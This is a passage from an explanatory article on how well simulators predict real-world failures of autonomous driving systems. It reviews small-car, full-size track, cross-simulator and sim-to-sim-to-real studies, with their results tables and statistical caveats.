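The vehicle was a Donkey Car, a small open-source research car, with a camera and a depth sensor that reaches 5 m. Its virtual copy ran in the Unity game engine. Four motion-capture cameras tracked the real car 100 times a second, with an error of less than a millimetre in a calibration test.

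The researchers tested two driving systems. One is a neural network, trained on 50 recorded laps of the real track, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other is a modular system that groups points from the depth sensor into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it. The modular system got its position from the motion-capture cameras, which a car on a street wouldn't have. Neither system was trained in the simulator, so the study shows how well simulation works as a test but not how training in simulation biases a policy.

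The first two scenarios used a 4 by 4 m track. In one, two obstacles stood in plain view on straight stretches. In the other, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it, so the car had less time to react. The third scenario took place in a larger room with a different floor, narrower lane markings and an unfamiliar background. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving the track.

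| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
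| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Over all 29 runs, the systems failed 5 times in simulation and 7 times on physical vehicles. The totals are similar, but whenever a system failed a scenario in one setting, it worked in the same scenario in the other.

### What caused each mismatch

Simulated images caused the camera network's failures at the bend, which were false alarms. The failures were the same in a real car when the network still received simulated images, but they all disappeared when it received real images with virtual obstacles added. The network had been trained on real photographs, so the simulated images differed from its training data. Their structural similarity to real images was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.93 for the real images with virtual obstacles.

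In the new room, the real car left the track in all three runs, while the simulated one finished every time. The researchers think the simulator left out the visual changes that disrupted the network in the real room. That is plausible, but they skipped the vehicle-in-the-loop test there, so they can't rule out that the car's real motion contributed. The result also shows that one simulator can underestimate a system's performance in one scenario and overestimate it in another.

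The modular system's failures at the bend were also cases of false confidence. To find the cause, the researchers bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the exact position of each obstacle, a privileged observation. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs. The system had apparently detected the obstacles too late from the real depth data, whereas the simulated data was too clean to cause this problem. However, the real car also failed twice with simulated sensor data, at different places on the track, so its motion may have contributed. With only eight runs, the two failures could also be due to chance.

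The virtual car turned more tightly than the real one. With the same steering commands, the real car's turning radius averaged 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. The published errors imply that the virtual car's radius was 0.98 m in both directions. The researchers suspect that its developers had calibrated it on right turns. Despite the mismatch, both cars completed every run when the planner had exact obstacle positions. A system that corrects its steering many times a second can compensate for a car that turns too tightly, at least at this speed.

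Mixed reality matched the physical outcome in every row, but only the obstacles were virtual, which left little room for simulation error. It also requires a real car, a track and a tracking system. Its main advantage is that hitting a virtual obstacle can't damage the car. The study took more than 185 hours of running time, including over 20 hours of physical driving.

### How far a small car can stand for a full-size one

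The Donkey Car averaged about 0.6 m/s in its throttle tests. At that speed, its tightest average turn produces a sideways acceleration of 0.33 m/s², about 3% of gravity. Tests like these can't show how a full-size car behaves when its tyres approach the limit of their grip or its weight shifts under hard braking.

Delays are also less serious at low speed. The small car's sensors delivered 20 frames a second, and the car moved about 3 cm between frames. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 cm in the same time, so a delay that barely affects the small car could cause a full-size one to hit something.

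Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test whether their results transfer to full-size vehicles. They expect similar problems there, though of a different magnitude, and acknowledge that their simulator's simple graphics may have made the gap look larger. The kinds of error they found probably carry over, since a full-size car can also encounter unfamiliar images or detect an obstacle too late, but the failure rates do not. Only one of the 235 studies in the survey examined whether small vehicles are a suitable substitute for full-size ones.

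### A full-size car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a paired test with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ. They wrote the scenarios and the safety rules in a precise form that a program could use to generate test cases. After simulating these, they selected some to repeat on a test track. Their results fit the same kind of table as the invented example:

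| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 | 1 |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 | 5 |

Three of the eight unsafe verdicts were false alarms, and one of the 15 safe verdicts was wrong. If the two kinds of test were unrelated, a match this strong would occur less than 1% of the time, so the simulator helped to find dangerous situations. This calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

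One of the 15 safe verdicts was wrong, a rate of 7%, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The error deserves more attention than its share suggests, because if engineers simulated 1,000 cases that all came out safe, the same rate would mean that about 67 of them were unsafe on the track.

The table also can't show what proportion of all real failures the simulator would miss. Fremont and colleagues chose which cases to repeat after seeing the simulated results, so unsafe cases may be far more common among the 23 runs than among all the cases they could have tested. Estimating that proportion would require a random sample of cases, most of which would probably be uneventful.

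Collecting such a sample would take a lot of work, because setting up the track tests took eight people half a day. The results also varied between runs, so some of the four mismatches may be due to ordinary variation rather than a fault in the simulator.

### When two simulators disagree

Testing a system in a second simulator is much cheaper than testing it on a track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They kept the scene deliberately simple, with a pedestrian crossing a straight road from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction until it had found 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

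In PreScan, the system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the 400 scenarios. Only 78 of these failures (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of 236 failures found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan.

In 106 of the 151 failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, probably because cars and people move differently in the two simulators. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but the system detected the pedestrian. Differences in the simulators' sensor models, or in the pedestrians' clothing and running style, may explain this.

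The simulators also exchange data with the warning system in different ways. In Pro-SiVIC, messages arrived faster than the system could read them, and about a fifth were lost. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

Tests in the two simulators led to different conclusions about when the system fails. The only failure condition common to both was a speed of 72 km/h or more, at which the system failed in every scenario the search had found. Without a physical test, nobody can tell which simulator's other failure conditions are correct.

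Simulators still disagree in more recent work. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example in which one lane-keeping system drove along the same 70 m road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Sorokin and colleagues count a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures they found were valid. Searching with two simulators together raised the share to 70%.

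This method filters out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, so it should reduce false alarms. It can't detect an error that all the simulators share, such as sensor data that is always too clean. Discarding every failure that doesn't appear in all of them could also increase false confidence, because a failure that appears in only one simulator may be real.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) similarly reports that two general-purpose simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone. But those failures occurred in another simulation, a digital twin of a small vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that neither result shows that simulators that agree with each other will also agree with a physical test.

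### Predicting transfer from a second simulator

For *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Buitenweg (2025) trained 20 steering policies in CARLA by reinforcement learning, using colour, greyscale or segmented images. He then compared how each policy performed in CARLA, in a much simpler simulator called Gym-Duckietown, and on a Duckiebot, a small robot that drives on a model road. Each policy had ten attempts to complete a lap with the robot.

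Success rates in CARLA hardly distinguished the policies. Seventeen of the 20 completed every lap there, but their success rates on the robot ranged from 0 to 80%. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. The two missing correlations are undefined because every policy in the group scored 100% in CARLA.

| Images | Policies | CARLA, correlation with robot | CARLA, average difference | Gym-Duckietown, correlation with robot | Gym-Duckietown, average difference |
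|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8 | – | 66.3 | 0.80 | 10.6 |
| Greyscale | 8 | −0.01 | 75.8 | 0.41 | 14.9 |
| Segmented | 4 | – | 47.5 | 0.89 | 1.5 |

Gym-Duckietown came much closer to the robot's results, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation of 0.89 comes from four policies. With the robot, three of them completed five of their ten laps and the fourth completed six, so one extra lap accounts for all the variation in their physical results. For colour images, excluding the best policy lowers the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.53.

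Gym-Duckietown models the robot's own environment, and its test track had almost the same layout as the physical one. CARLA's test took place in an unrelated town where the policies had also trained. Because of these differences, Buitenweg's results don't show that simple simulators predict reality better than detailed ones. They suggest instead that a test simulator should resemble the place where the policy will drive and should not be the one it trained in, though they can't show which matters more. Rebuilding the robot's track in CARLA and testing the same policies there would help to separate these two factors.

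The second simulator sometimes gave false confidence too. A greyscale policy trained in Gym-Duckietown completed 84% of its laps there but only 10% with the robot. Buitenweg concludes that real-world tests are still necessary. He also found that wheel slip and differences in turning radius, which his method did not cover, had a large effect on the robot.

### How little evidence there is

From 4,195 publications, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies that measure the gap in testing or try to reduce it. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality directly, but the comparison may cover only images or sensor readings. The survey sorts the main measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report more than one family, nine report three or more, and three report all four.

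A study that measures only one family can't show whether, for instance, an error in the simulated images leads to a crash. Even several measurements don't establish the connection unless researchers change one part of the simulation and see whether the verdict changes, as in the Donkey Car experiments.

Nine of the 235 studies are about transferring policies from simulation to reality. The survey doesn't cover all research on the subject, because it left out papers that deal only with training. It also included only peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards, so it omits most of what companies know from their own tests. Outsiders can rarely check the included studies, since 188 of them released no code, data or other material.

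The survey also separates the real data used to build a simulator from the real data used to test it. Real recordings make the images of HUGSIM or comma.ai's world model more realistic, but they are not evidence that a policy which passes in simulation will pass on the road. Suppose a recorded driver passed a parked van at 30 km/h, and a policy passes it at 50 in simulation. The recording shows what the van looked like, but not whether a car at the higher speed could have stopped if somebody had stepped out. The simulated result depends on the simulator's models of braking, tyres and people, which may be wrong however accurately the van is rendered.

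To check a simulator's results, engineers need physical drives that they did not use to build it. Luo and colleagues found a close match in AlpaSim, but they rebuilt each scene from the same real drive they compared it with. In a stricter test, engineers would rebuild a street from one drive, predict in simulation how a different policy would behave there, and then send a car with that policy down the real street.
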